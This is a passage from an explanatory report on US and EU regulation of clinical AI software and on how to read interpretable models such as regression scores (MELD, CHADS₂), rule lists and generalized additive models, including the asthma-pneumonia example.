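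The score also produces a single figure rather than a list of options. The FDA considers such a specific output to fail the condition about supporting recommendations. But it says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. A developer relying on this policy would still have to show doctors the inputs, the validation results and how each of the patient's results affected their risk. Because the score is readable, the developer can show these effects easily and exactly.

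Adding more data could change the score's legal status. The FDA treats repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern, and its examples of devices include one that estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of troponin results over 24 hours. But software that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel can qualify for the exemption. The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that there is a continuum between single and continuous measurements, so a developer who added the trend in a patient's lactate would need to check where the new version falls.

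The X-ray classifier is a device because it analyses a medical image, so its developer has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices. Adding a heat map or replacing the network with a readable model wouldn't change that.

A report-drafting model is also a device if it works from the radiograph. A tool that works only from findings a radiologist has already written may be treated differently. Under its guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that turns such findings into a proposed summary, with a diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to revise and finalise. But the FDA would oversee the same software as a device if it based the recommendation on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. A language model may cite a guideline without having based its draft on it, so the developer would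 need evidence of where the recommendation came from.

### Generative tools

The January guidance has no separate rules for generative models. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) released a discussion paper about them, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and says it isn't meant to change policy. Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that there were more than 500. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no medical device on the market was using generative AI in a regulated way.

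The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper does not settle which generative tools are devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require.

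Many generative tools rely on a large model from another company. The paper suggests that this company could voluntarily file information about its model with the FDA, for example in a model card (a short document describing the model). Device makers could then refer to the file with the company's permission, but would still have to evaluate their own finished product. The file could help a regulator assess a report-drafting tool, but a radiologist couldn't use it to find out why a draft mentions a nodule.

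### Information about predictive tools in health records

Another set of federal rules covers electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for this software, which hospitals rely on to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes" describing the tool. According to a blog post, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its known risks, its training data, its validation and the plans for monitoring it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds out-of-scope uses and whether the tool uses particular demographic or social data. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen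 or through a link.

These requirements stand until 28 December 2026, when a new rule, HTI-5, removes them. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, confirms the date. ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven, with one revision dropping the AI "model card" requirements, according to its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still drops the model card requirements, along with developers' duty to apply risk management to their predictive tools.

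The source attributes document a tool's data, performance and origins. Publishing the blood-test score's weights would not have met the requirement, because weights don't show who funded the score or which patients supplied the data. A post hoc explanation of one patient's result would not have met it either. The rule matters most for tools that come with a hospital's record system, like the blood-test score. It usually would not have covered an X-ray classifier that a hospital buys separately for its radiology department.

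ONC said it made the change because clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The first reason is weak because, as Nonalgorithmic points out, the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, and they need the information before a doctor sees an alert. Most public comments opposed the removal.

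A developer who wants the Cures Act exemption must still let clinicians review the basis for its software's recommendations, and the FDA recommends doing this partly by describing the data and the validation studies. The post therefore slightly overstates its case when it argues that only the nondiscrimination rule still applies to the many tools outside the FDA's device review. But the FDA doesn't review exempt software before it goes on sale, so a hospital can't assume that anyone has checked the developer's descriptions. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and asking for them again whenever the vendor updates the model.

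### The European Union's AI Act

Most duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software. The Act also lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, classifying emergency calls, and public authorities' decisions about eligibility for healthcare services.

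In the 2024 text, the duties for listed uses apply from 2 August 2026 and those for medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A month later, it proposed changing device law so that most of these duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The final amendments may differ from these proposals, so developers and hospitals should check the current consolidated text of the Act before relying on any of these dates.

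Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and its training data. If the system can produce information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that capability. Article 13 is therefore mainly a documentation requirement. A readable model or a heat map could help staff interpret an output, but the developer would still have to supply the instructions.

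Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. An X-ray classifier without heat maps could arguably comply if radiologists see the original film, know how often the classifier misses a pneumothorax and are free to disagree with it. A report-drafting tool would be harder to defend if radiologists had to sign drafts too quickly to compare them with the images.

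Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation when a hospital or other organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It has to give reasons, but doesn't have to set out the model's full computation. Documentation of average accuracy wouldn't meet this requirement, and a post hoc attribution would explain at most the software's part in the decision.

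The right covers only the uses on the Act's list, except critical infrastructure. If the X-ray classifier is high-risk only because it is a medical device, a patient whose pneumothorax it missed has no claim under Article 86, and the same applies to the report-drafting model. The blood-test score could be covered if an emergency department used it for triage, although it is debatable whether a fixed regression counts as AI under the Act. The hospital could easily show a patient how her age and laboratory results produced her score. It would also have to explain how staff used the score, including the threshold they applied and whether a nurse changed her place in the queue.

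## Reading a regression model

A hospital can show a patient exactly how her laboratory results produced a regression score because the score is a sum, and each result adds its own part. Linear regression, the simplest kind, predicts a quantity such as blood pressure:

predicted value = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The x's are the patient's input features. The b's are coefficients, or weights, fitted to bring the predictions as close as possible to the outcomes of past patients. The constant b₀ is the same for everyone.

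A coefficient is the change in the prediction when its input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. Suppose a model of systolic blood pressure gives age in years a coefficient of 0.5. Two patients ten years apart in age who match on every other input will get predictions 5 mmHg apart, whatever the values of those other inputs. Watson (2021), in *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, traces this way of reading coefficients to Laplace and Gauss in the early nineteenth century.

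To explain one patient's prediction, a doctor can compare her with an average patient. Each input's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between her value and the average value. If the average age is 60, being 70 adds 5 mmHg to a patient's prediction. The contributions of all the inputs add up to exactly the difference between her prediction and the average patient's. This local explanation is faithful because the contributions come directly from the model's formula.

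### The MELD score

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) ranks people waiting for a liver transplant by their risk of dying soon without one. The original version uses three blood test results: bilirubin, a pigment that the liver clears; INR, which rises when blood clots slowly; and creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear.

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

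Here ln is the natural logarithm, and bilirubin and creatinine are in mg/dL. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores 5.24 + 7.76 + 3.88 + 6.43, or about 23.

Because of the logarithms, each doubling of a result adds the same number of points. Doubling bilirubin adds 2.6 points, whether it goes from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 20. Doubling creatinine adds 6.6 and doubling INR adds 7.8. OPTN/UNOS's *Enhancing Liver Distribution* (2017), a policy notice from the US transplant network, limits this by setting any of these results below 1 to 1, treating a creatinine above 4 as 4, and capping the score at 40. So a rise in bilirubin from 0.5 to 1 adds no points.

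INR gives this patient the most points, but it may not be what sets her apart from other candidates. The table compares her with a hypothetical typical candidate.

| Input | Patient | Points | Typical candidate | Points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin | 4 | 5.24 | 3 | 4.15 | +1.09 |
| INR | 2 | 7.76 | 2 | 7.76 | 0 |
| Creatinine | 1.5 | 3.88 | 1.2 | 1.74 | +2.14 |
| Constant | | 6.43 | | 6.43 | 0 |
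| Total | | 23.3 | | 20.1 | +3.2 |

Her INR explains none of the difference, because the typical candidate's is just as high, while creatinine accounts for two thirds of it. Both ways of counting are correct, so which input contributed most depends on the comparison chosen. A score of 20 is realistic for the typical candidate, at least on the current version of the score. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, report a median of 20 among adults who joined the US waiting list between July 2023 and June 2025.

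According to *Early Radiological Intervention in Budd–Chiari Syndrome*, a study of a rare liver disease, researchers derived MELD with a Cox model rather than a linear regression, to estimate three-month mortality in cirrhosis patients who were having a shunt placed. A Cox model predicts survival times. Like a linear regression, it computes a weighted sum, but the sum is the logarithm of a relative death rate. MELD multiplies that sum by ten, so under the original model, a score ten points higher means a death rate about 2.7 times as high. The score is not a probability, so to turn 23 into a risk, a doctor needs data on what happened to patients with similar scores. The same study cites a three-month mortality of 19.6% for scores from 20 to 29.

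The current formula doesn't show that its constant once depended on the cause of the liver disease. An older form, which *Development and validation of a prognostic score for TIPS placement* still uses, adds 6.4 points only if the cause is something other than alcohol or blocked bile flow. The transplant network's formula adds 6.43 for everyone, so the constant doesn't affect the ranking.

The version now in use for American adults is MELD 3.0, which replaced a version with sodium, MELD-Na, in July 2023. Most allocation systems worldwide still use MELD or MELD-Na, according to *Excluding Ascites From the GEMA‐Na Score Does Not Impact Outcome Predictions*, a 2026 paper on a rival score. Cafarella (2022), in *Improving Liver Allocation*, a briefing for the transplant network's board, gives the new formula:

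MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

With normal sodium and albumin, the example patient still scores about 23 if male and about 24 if female. If sodium falls to 130 and albumin to 2.5, the male patient's score rises to about 28.

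### Odds ratios

The blood-test score for emergency patients has to produce a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1, and a plain weighted sum can go outside that range. Logistic regression solves this by letting the sum stand for the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

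Adding to the log-odds means multiplying the odds, so papers usually report e raised to the power of the coefficient, called the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 means that one more unit of the input doubles the odds.

When the odds double, the risk less than doubles, and the size of the increase depends on the starting risk. A patient with a 5% risk has odds of 5 to 95. Doubling them gives 10 to 95, which is a risk of 9.5%, an increase of 4.5 percentage points. A patient with a 50% risk has odds of 1 to 1. Doubling them gives 2 to 1, which is a risk of 67%, an increase of 17 points from the same coefficient. A doctor therefore needs the patient's starting risk as well as the odds ratio to know what a result means for her patient.

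In logistic regression, contributions still add up exactly, but only in log-odds. Suppose a high potassium and a high lactate each double the odds for a patient who starts at 5%. The first takes the risk to 9.5% and the second to 17.4%, so whichever result is counted second seems to matter more. The order is arbitrary, so software that reports contributions in percentage points needs a convention for dividing the total. One such convention is Shapley values, which average each result's contribution over all possible orders.

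### Mistaking coefficients for causes

The most common misreading is to treat a coefficient as the effect of changing its input. Epidemiologists call one form of this the Table 2 fallacy, after the table where medical papers usually list adjusted results. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes a hypothetical study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. The researchers put HIV, smoking and age into one logistic regression because smoking and age could affect the chances of both infection and stroke.

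If those assumptions are right and there is no other confounding, the three coefficients measure different things, even though they appear in the same column. The HIV coefficient estimates the whole effect of infection. The smoking coefficient estimates only part of the effect of smoking. In the example, smoking also makes HIV infection more likely, and the model holds HIV fixed, so the coefficient excludes any strokes that smoking causes through HIV. The age coefficient leaves out even more, because age acts partly through smoking and partly through HIV.

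The problem gets worse if an unmeasured factor, such as poverty, affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still valid, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks that path. But the smoking coefficient now includes some of poverty's effect on stroke. So does the age coefficient, even though age and poverty are unrelated in this example. Both influence smoking, so they become associated among people who smoke the same amount.

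*Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on regression for prediction and for intervention, concludes that estimating the effect of a second exposure generally requires a second model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, goes further and says that coefficients other than the exposure's are not worth reporting. That advice suits a study of one exposure, but it can't apply to a clinical score, because users need every coefficient to calculate the score, and its developers usually haven't chosen the inputs to isolate any one input's effect.

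Under MELD's 2017 rules, for example, a patient who has had two dialysis treatments in the past week gets a creatinine value of 4, whatever the laboratory measured. If her creatinine was 1.5, starting dialysis adds more than nine points to her score. This makes sense as a prediction because people who need dialysis are very ill, but a reader who mistook it for a causal effect would see a reason to avoid dialysis. Albumin raises the opposite problem in MELD 3.0, because an infusion lowers the score without repairing the liver. Cafarella reports that some commenters feared doctors would withhold infusions to protect a patient's place on the transplant list. The committee kept albumin because it improved the predictions.

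A reader can catch most of these mistakes by asking whether each input could change any of the others and whether doctors treat patients differently because of it. If either is true, the coefficient is probably not the effect of changing that input. Asking the second question would have revealed the problem with the pneumonia model, which rated asthma as protective because patients with asthma got intensive care sooner.

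### Correlated inputs

A coefficient can have the opposite sign from the one a doctor expects when two inputs rise and fall together. Creatinine and urea, for example, both build up when the kidneys fail. Suppose the correlation with some measure of severity is 0.5 for creatinine and 0.3 for urea, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. Either input alone would get a positive coefficient. In a model with both, and with all three variables standardized, creatinine gets 0.72 and urea gets −0.28.

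The negative coefficient for urea is calculated correctly, even though patients with high urea are more ill in general. It means that among patients with the same creatinine, those with higher urea were slightly less ill in these data. The estimate may be based on very few people, since patients with high urea and low creatinine are uncommon.

Sometimes an input's association with the outcome appears only after another input is added to the regression. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* analyses a classic example in which the death rate is 50% with or without a treatment. The treatment's coefficient is zero at first, but becomes nonzero when the regression also includes sex, which is related to both treatment and death.

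The usual warning signs are a coefficient that contradicts basic medicine, a very wide confidence interval on an input that ought to matter, and a coefficient that switches between positive and negative when the developers remove another variable. A reader who has only the final formula can't run that last check, so the developers should publish the correlations between inputs. Until they do, it is safer to interpret creatinine and urea together, as measures of kidney function.

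Sex and height are so closely related that a model with both would have performed worse than a model with either, so the developers of MELD 3.0 kept only sex, which had the larger and more consistent association with death. But Cafarella explains that the underlying problem is muscle. Creatinine comes from muscle, so a person with little muscle can have failing kidneys and an unremarkable creatinine result. The 1.33 points for women stand in for a measurement that the score doesn't have, and reading them as the biological effect of being female would be a serious mistake. A muscular woman gets the points, while a frail man doesn't. Boys who join the waiting list between the ages of 12 and 17 also get them, because the committee found no difference between the sexes at that age and wanted to treat all adolescents alike.

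### Different units

The size of a coefficient depends on the units of its input. A coefficient of 0.05 per year of age is equivalent to 0.5 per decade. Westreich and Greenland warn against "misleadingly small units" such as single years and single cigarettes, which can make a substantial association look trivial.

To compare the inputs of a regression model, a reader should multiply each coefficient by a difference that occurs between patients. In MELD 3.0, the coefficient for INR is 9.09, about eleven times the coefficient for sodium, which is 0.82. But the INR coefficient applies to the logarithm of INR, so doubling INR adds only 6.3 points. Sodium can fall by 12 units before it reaches the formula's lower limit, which adds 9.8 points if bilirubin is normal.

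Researchers often make coefficients easier to compare by standardising the inputs, which means measuring each one in standard deviations. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) rank the inputs of a heart disease model this way in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*. But standardised coefficients depend on how much each input varies between patients. In a clinic where almost everyone's sodium is normal, sodium would rank low even if it mattered just as much to the occasional patient with a low value.

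Users can also enter a value in the wrong units. Many laboratories report creatinine in µmol/L, and 1.5 mg/dL is about 133 µmol/L. If someone types 133 into the original MELD formula, the formula caps it at 4 mg/dL, and the patient who should score 23 gets a plausible 33. The total alone would hide the mistake, but a display that listed each input's points would show creatinine at its maximum.

### Interactions

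A regression without product terms, such as the original MELD, assumes that each input's contribution to the score doesn't depend on the other inputs. When the transplant network added sodium to MELD, it also added a product of sodium and the initial score. As a result, each unit of sodium below 137 adds 0.9 points for a patient whose initial score is 12, a third of a point at 30, and nothing at 40.

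It is easy to see when a regression formula leaves out interactions, because it never multiplies two inputs together, but it is harder to tell whether any of the missing interactions matter. A hospital can check by comparing predicted and actual deaths among patients who have two risk factors. If the model is accurate for patients with only one of them but predicts too few deaths for patients with both, it probably needs a product term for those two factors.

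When a model has product terms, Westreich and Greenland point out, the single coefficient for an input applies only where the other input in the product equals zero. In MELD 3.0, each unit of missing albumin adds 1.85 points only when the logarithm of creatinine is zero, which means a creatinine of 1. Each missing unit adds 0.9 points at a creatinine of 1.7 and only 0.2 at 2.5. Above about 2.7 the sign changes, and low albumin very slightly reduces the score. A clinician who read only the coefficient 1.85 would not expect this reduction. It is at most a third of a point, so it hardly matters to patients, and it is almost certainly a by-product of the formula's shape.

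### Long formulas

A long regression is as hard to keep in mind as a large decision tree. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, and a correlation or interaction within any pair affects how to read the coefficients. Developers can reduce the number of inputs with the lasso, a fitting method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Splines lengthen the model by replacing one input with several functions. They often fit a curved relationship better, but Westreich and Greenland note that the separate coefficients then have no simple meaning, and worry that researchers choose worse models to get a tidy table. A better solution is to plot the curve, which shows how the prediction changes across the whole range of the input.

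A formula is too long if doctors can't estimate, before calculating, how far a patient's score will move when one result changes. Most doctors could learn to do this with the original MELD, but MELD 3.0, with eight terms and a constant, is near the limit. The committee had alternative models that performed about as well, and it chose MELD 3.0 partly because the scores kept their familiar range and meaning, which doctors would find easier to understand.

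### An exact account of an imperfect model

A correct reading of a regression describes the model exactly, but it describes the disease only if the model is right. Watson makes the same distinction between a feature's importance in nature and its importance in a fitted model. The original MELD formula was public from the start, yet it underestimated the risk to women. Cafarella cites research showing that women got 1 to 2.4 fewer points than men with similar kidney function. Researchers could not have found this from the formula alone; they also needed outcome data for each sex and some knowledge of where creatinine comes from. Once they knew about the problem, the readable formula let them trace it to one term and correct for it.

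Studies disagree on whether the correction worked. In the developers' validation data, a net 33 of the 221 women who died moved into a higher score category under MELD 3.0. In *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) compared candidates listed before and after the change and concluded that it had failed to close the gap. Their figures are less conclusive, since women's 180-day survival was 0.95 percentage points below men's before the change and 0.51 points below afterwards, with overlapping confidence intervals in both periods. An earlier before-and-after comparison, which Healio (2024) covered, found that the disparities had narrowed.

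Di Napoli and colleagues also found a larger problem, which is that MELD 3.0 leaves out age. It gives a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old the same score if they have the same sex and blood results. Yet among candidates with scores above 34, 180-day survival was 87.5% for those aged 18 to 35 and 65% for those aged 65 or over. Readers can see from the formula that age is missing, but researchers had to follow patients to learn how much difference that makes.

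## Building a more flexible model that can still be read

A simple regression assumes that every extra year of age adds the same amount to the score. Real risks often don't rise that steadily. The risk of dying from pneumonia, for example, hardly changes between the ages of 18 and 50 but climbs steeply after about 66. Several kinds of model can capture such a pattern and still be readable, so a developer whose regression misses it doesn't have to go straight to a black box.

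### Comparing a readable model with a black box

Before accepting a black-box model, the developer should fit a readable model using the same inputs from the same patients, and test both models on new patients.

The first thing to compare is discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

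The second is calibration, or whether the predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should have the outcome. A model that predicted double everyone's true risk would have the same AUC as a correct one, but doctors who relied on it would treat too many people. Many papers report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

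The new patients should preferably come from another hospital. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* reports that a black box had an AUC of 0.964 on held-out patients from the original setting and 0.858 at a different hospital. That drop is larger than most gaps between readable models and black boxes described below, so a small lead on one hospital's data is weak evidence of which model will do better elsewhere.

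Finally, the developer should ask whether the difference would change anyone's treatment. One way is to calculate net benefit at the risk threshold where doctors would act:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

If doctors treat anyone with a risk above 10%, they accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Net benefit is therefore the number of true positives minus a ninth of the number of false positives. Suppose that among 1,000 patients a black box correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 200, while a readable model correctly flags 78 and wrongly flags 190. The net benefits are 57.8 and 56.9 per 1,000, a difference of about one correctly treated patient. A hospital might reasonably accept that loss for a model its staff can check.

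A black box should be compared with a strong readable model. *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, a study of acute kidney injury, found that a black box had a higher net benefit than other models across a broad range of thresholds. One of its comparisons was with a deliberately small regression of eight routine measurements. This comparison shows what the black box adds to a simple bedside assessment, but not how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model, because a larger readable model might have closed some of the gap.

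### Point scores

A point score is a regression with a few inputs and whole-number weights, so a doctor can add it up in her head. CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke, mini-stroke or clot. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and a previous mini-stroke scores four.

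Doctors have traditionally built these scores by hand. A shortcut is to fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients, but this can throw away information. If three risk factors have coefficients of 0.4 and a fourth has 1.4, rounding leaves only the fourth, although the other three together matter nearly as much. Multiplying the coefficients by a constant before rounding helps, but the result may still not be the best whole-number score.

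RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin describes, searches for the whole-number weights directly. It gives each input between −10 and 10 points and minimises the sum of the usual logistic regression error and a penalty for every input with a nonzero number of points. A larger penalty produces a score with fewer inputs. With 20 candidate inputs there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible scores, so the program must rule out large groups at once instead of trying them all. Rudin reports that it finds the best score, or nearly the best, within minutes for a moderate number of inputs, whereas one of her medical collaborators had spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand.

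This simplicity means that estimated risk changes in steps. Under CHADS₂, a patient gains a point on her 75th birthday, while a 50-year-old and a 74-year-old get the same points for age. Adding more factors doesn't necessarily help. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a later version, adds vascular disease, female sex and a point for ages 65 to 74, yet it discriminated less well than CHADS₂ in the study described next. In CHA₂DS₂-VASc's own calibration data, estimated stroke risk fell from 9.6% at seven points to 6.7% at eight.

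### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of conditions that a doctor reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits the patient. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, built one as an alternative to CHADS₂. They used insurance records of 12,586 Americans with atrial fibrillation, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year, and more than 4,000 possible inputs. This is one of the lists they obtained:

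| First line that fits the patient | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder (usually an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| Earlier mini-stroke | 23.8% |
| Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without a stroke | 15.8% |
| Altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Anyone else aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Anyone else | 8.7% |

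The program first collected every condition, or pair of conditions, that applied to at least 10% of the patients, which gave about 2,200 candidates. It then started from a random list and repeatedly proposed moving, adding or removing a condition. It tended to keep changes that made the list fit the data better, but it also favored few rules and few conditions per rule. Ordinary decision-tree programs choose one question at a time and don't revise earlier choices, so a poor first question can spoil the whole tree.

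The list is easy to follow for one patient but also easy to misread. Each risk applies only to people who matched no earlier line, so the 23.8% is the risk for patients with a mini-stroke and no recorded cerebrovascular disorder, not for everyone who has had a mini-stroke. Diabetes isn't on the list, but that doesn't mean it is harmless. Everyone assigned to a line gets the same risk, so a 61-year-old and a 90-year-old with paralysis on one side both get 58.9%.

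The rule list had an AUC of 0.756, against 0.721 for CHADS₂ and 0.677 for CHA₂DS₂-VASc. The comparison somewhat favours the list, because the program learned it from patients in the same database, while the two scores were developed on other data. Random forests, a black box, reached 0.774. Letham and colleagues could match that by averaging over many rule lists, but nobody can read the average. Using a single readable list therefore lowered the AUC by about 0.02.

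Later programs can prove that they have found the best list. Rudin describes CORELS, which minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a list gets another rule only if that rule removes at least one error per 100 training cases.

Language models can now write rules too. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a language model statistical summaries of the training patients and ask it for relevant medical knowledge, such as sensible thresholds. It drafts a short program of if-then rules or points, then makes small edits in response to the program's errors. The software keeps each valid version, so a reviewer can see what changed. Xu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to the best other methods, with the clearest advantage on small datasets and rare outcomes. The language model is a black box, but a hospital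 can read the finished rules and run them without it. Reviewers still need to check where each threshold came from, because the language model may have supplied one that the hospital's data don't support.

### Curves in place of coefficients

Generalized additive models keep the sum from a regression but replace each straight line with a curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

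Each f is a curve that the program learns from the data. A doctor reads the model by looking at one graph per input. She can explain one patient's risk by finding the patient's value on each graph and reading off its contribution. As in logistic regression, the contributions add up exactly in log-odds.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted such a model to data from 14,199 patients with pneumonia. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The log-odds of death are therefore 0.62 higher for a patient aged 86 than for an otherwise identical patient aged 50, which makes the odds about 1.9 times as high.

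The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, is now a standard way to fit these curves. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the procedure. The program fits a very small decision tree to one input and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve. It then fits a small tree for the next input to the remaining error, and cycles through all the inputs many times. Because each step is small, the order of the inputs makes little difference. The final model contains many trees, but each uses only one input, so the program can add them up into one graph per input. An ordinary boosted-tree model mixes several inputs in each tree, so its trees can't be combined this way.

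A model with only single-input curves can't represent interactions between inputs. Developers can add a limited number of pairs of inputs, each drawn as a coloured grid with one input along each side. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs, and Caruana and colleagues kept the 10 that most improved the predictions. In the grid for age and cancer, cancer added the most risk for the youngest patients, perhaps because they had childhood cancers that treatment had not cured.

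The curves can also be misleading. The age curve dips after 100, but the dip is probably noise because very few patients were that old. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 resampled versions of the data and drew error bars to show how much each curve varied, which makes unreliable parts easier to spot. Correlated inputs cause the same problem as in a regression.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that models that choose among several diagnoses are harder to read. Each diagnosis has its own set of curves, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. A higher fever might raise the score for bronchitis but raise the score for pneumonia more, so the probability of bronchitis falls even though its curve rises.

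### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia data came from an American project in the mid-1990s to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The project also tested a program that learned readable rules, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have made patients with asthma less likely to get the care that had lowered their risk.

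The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and decided not to use them on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem by retraining the networks without that input, but they worried because they didn't know what else needed fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get intensive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective. So they chose logistic regression, even though it was less accurate. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

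A readable model revealed the pattern, and the researchers inferred that the black-box models shared it. People often retell this as a story about catching a black box's mistake. Padmanabhan and colleagues, for instance, attribute the finding to a black-box model.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with an additive model, and its graph for asthma showed the same pattern. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. The original project had not noticed either pattern. The graph for heart rate had a gap because the database stored normal rates as zero, so no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

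To repair the model, a developer can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the average prediction. Choosing the right value for asthma's effect is harder because almost all the asthma patients had received early, intensive treatment, and the data don't show how they would have done at home. The developer has to rely on medical judgement or find other data.

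Comparing AUCs won't show that the model needed this repair, because patients with asthma did die less often in these records. A model that rates them as low-risk will look more accurate on past patients than one that a doctor has corrected. Testing on another hospital's patients won't reveal the problem either if that hospital also sends people with asthma to intensive care. To find it, someone has to read the model and know how hospitals treat these patients.

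A person could read every graph in a model with 56 terms, but Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000, too many for anyone to examine in full. They could still explain individual predictions. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, most of them for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. Together, these contributions multiplied the odds of readmission by more than four. Such an explanation helps a doctor check one patient's prediction, but another pattern like the one for asthma could go unnoticed among the thousands of graphs.

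### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin argues that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate. Her claim is strongest for structured records with meaningful inputs, such as age or creatinine. For these, she argues, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the data is properly prepared. Readable models also aid that preparation by helping people find and fix errors in the data. In her work on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while understanding the results and reprocessing the data improved predictions significantly.

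Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate readable models. With data from a limited number of patients, many quite different models will fit almost equally well. She calls this collection a Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model, though there is no guarantee that anyone will find it. Several readable models may also be equally accurate but give different reasons for the same patient's risk, which makes that risk harder to explain.

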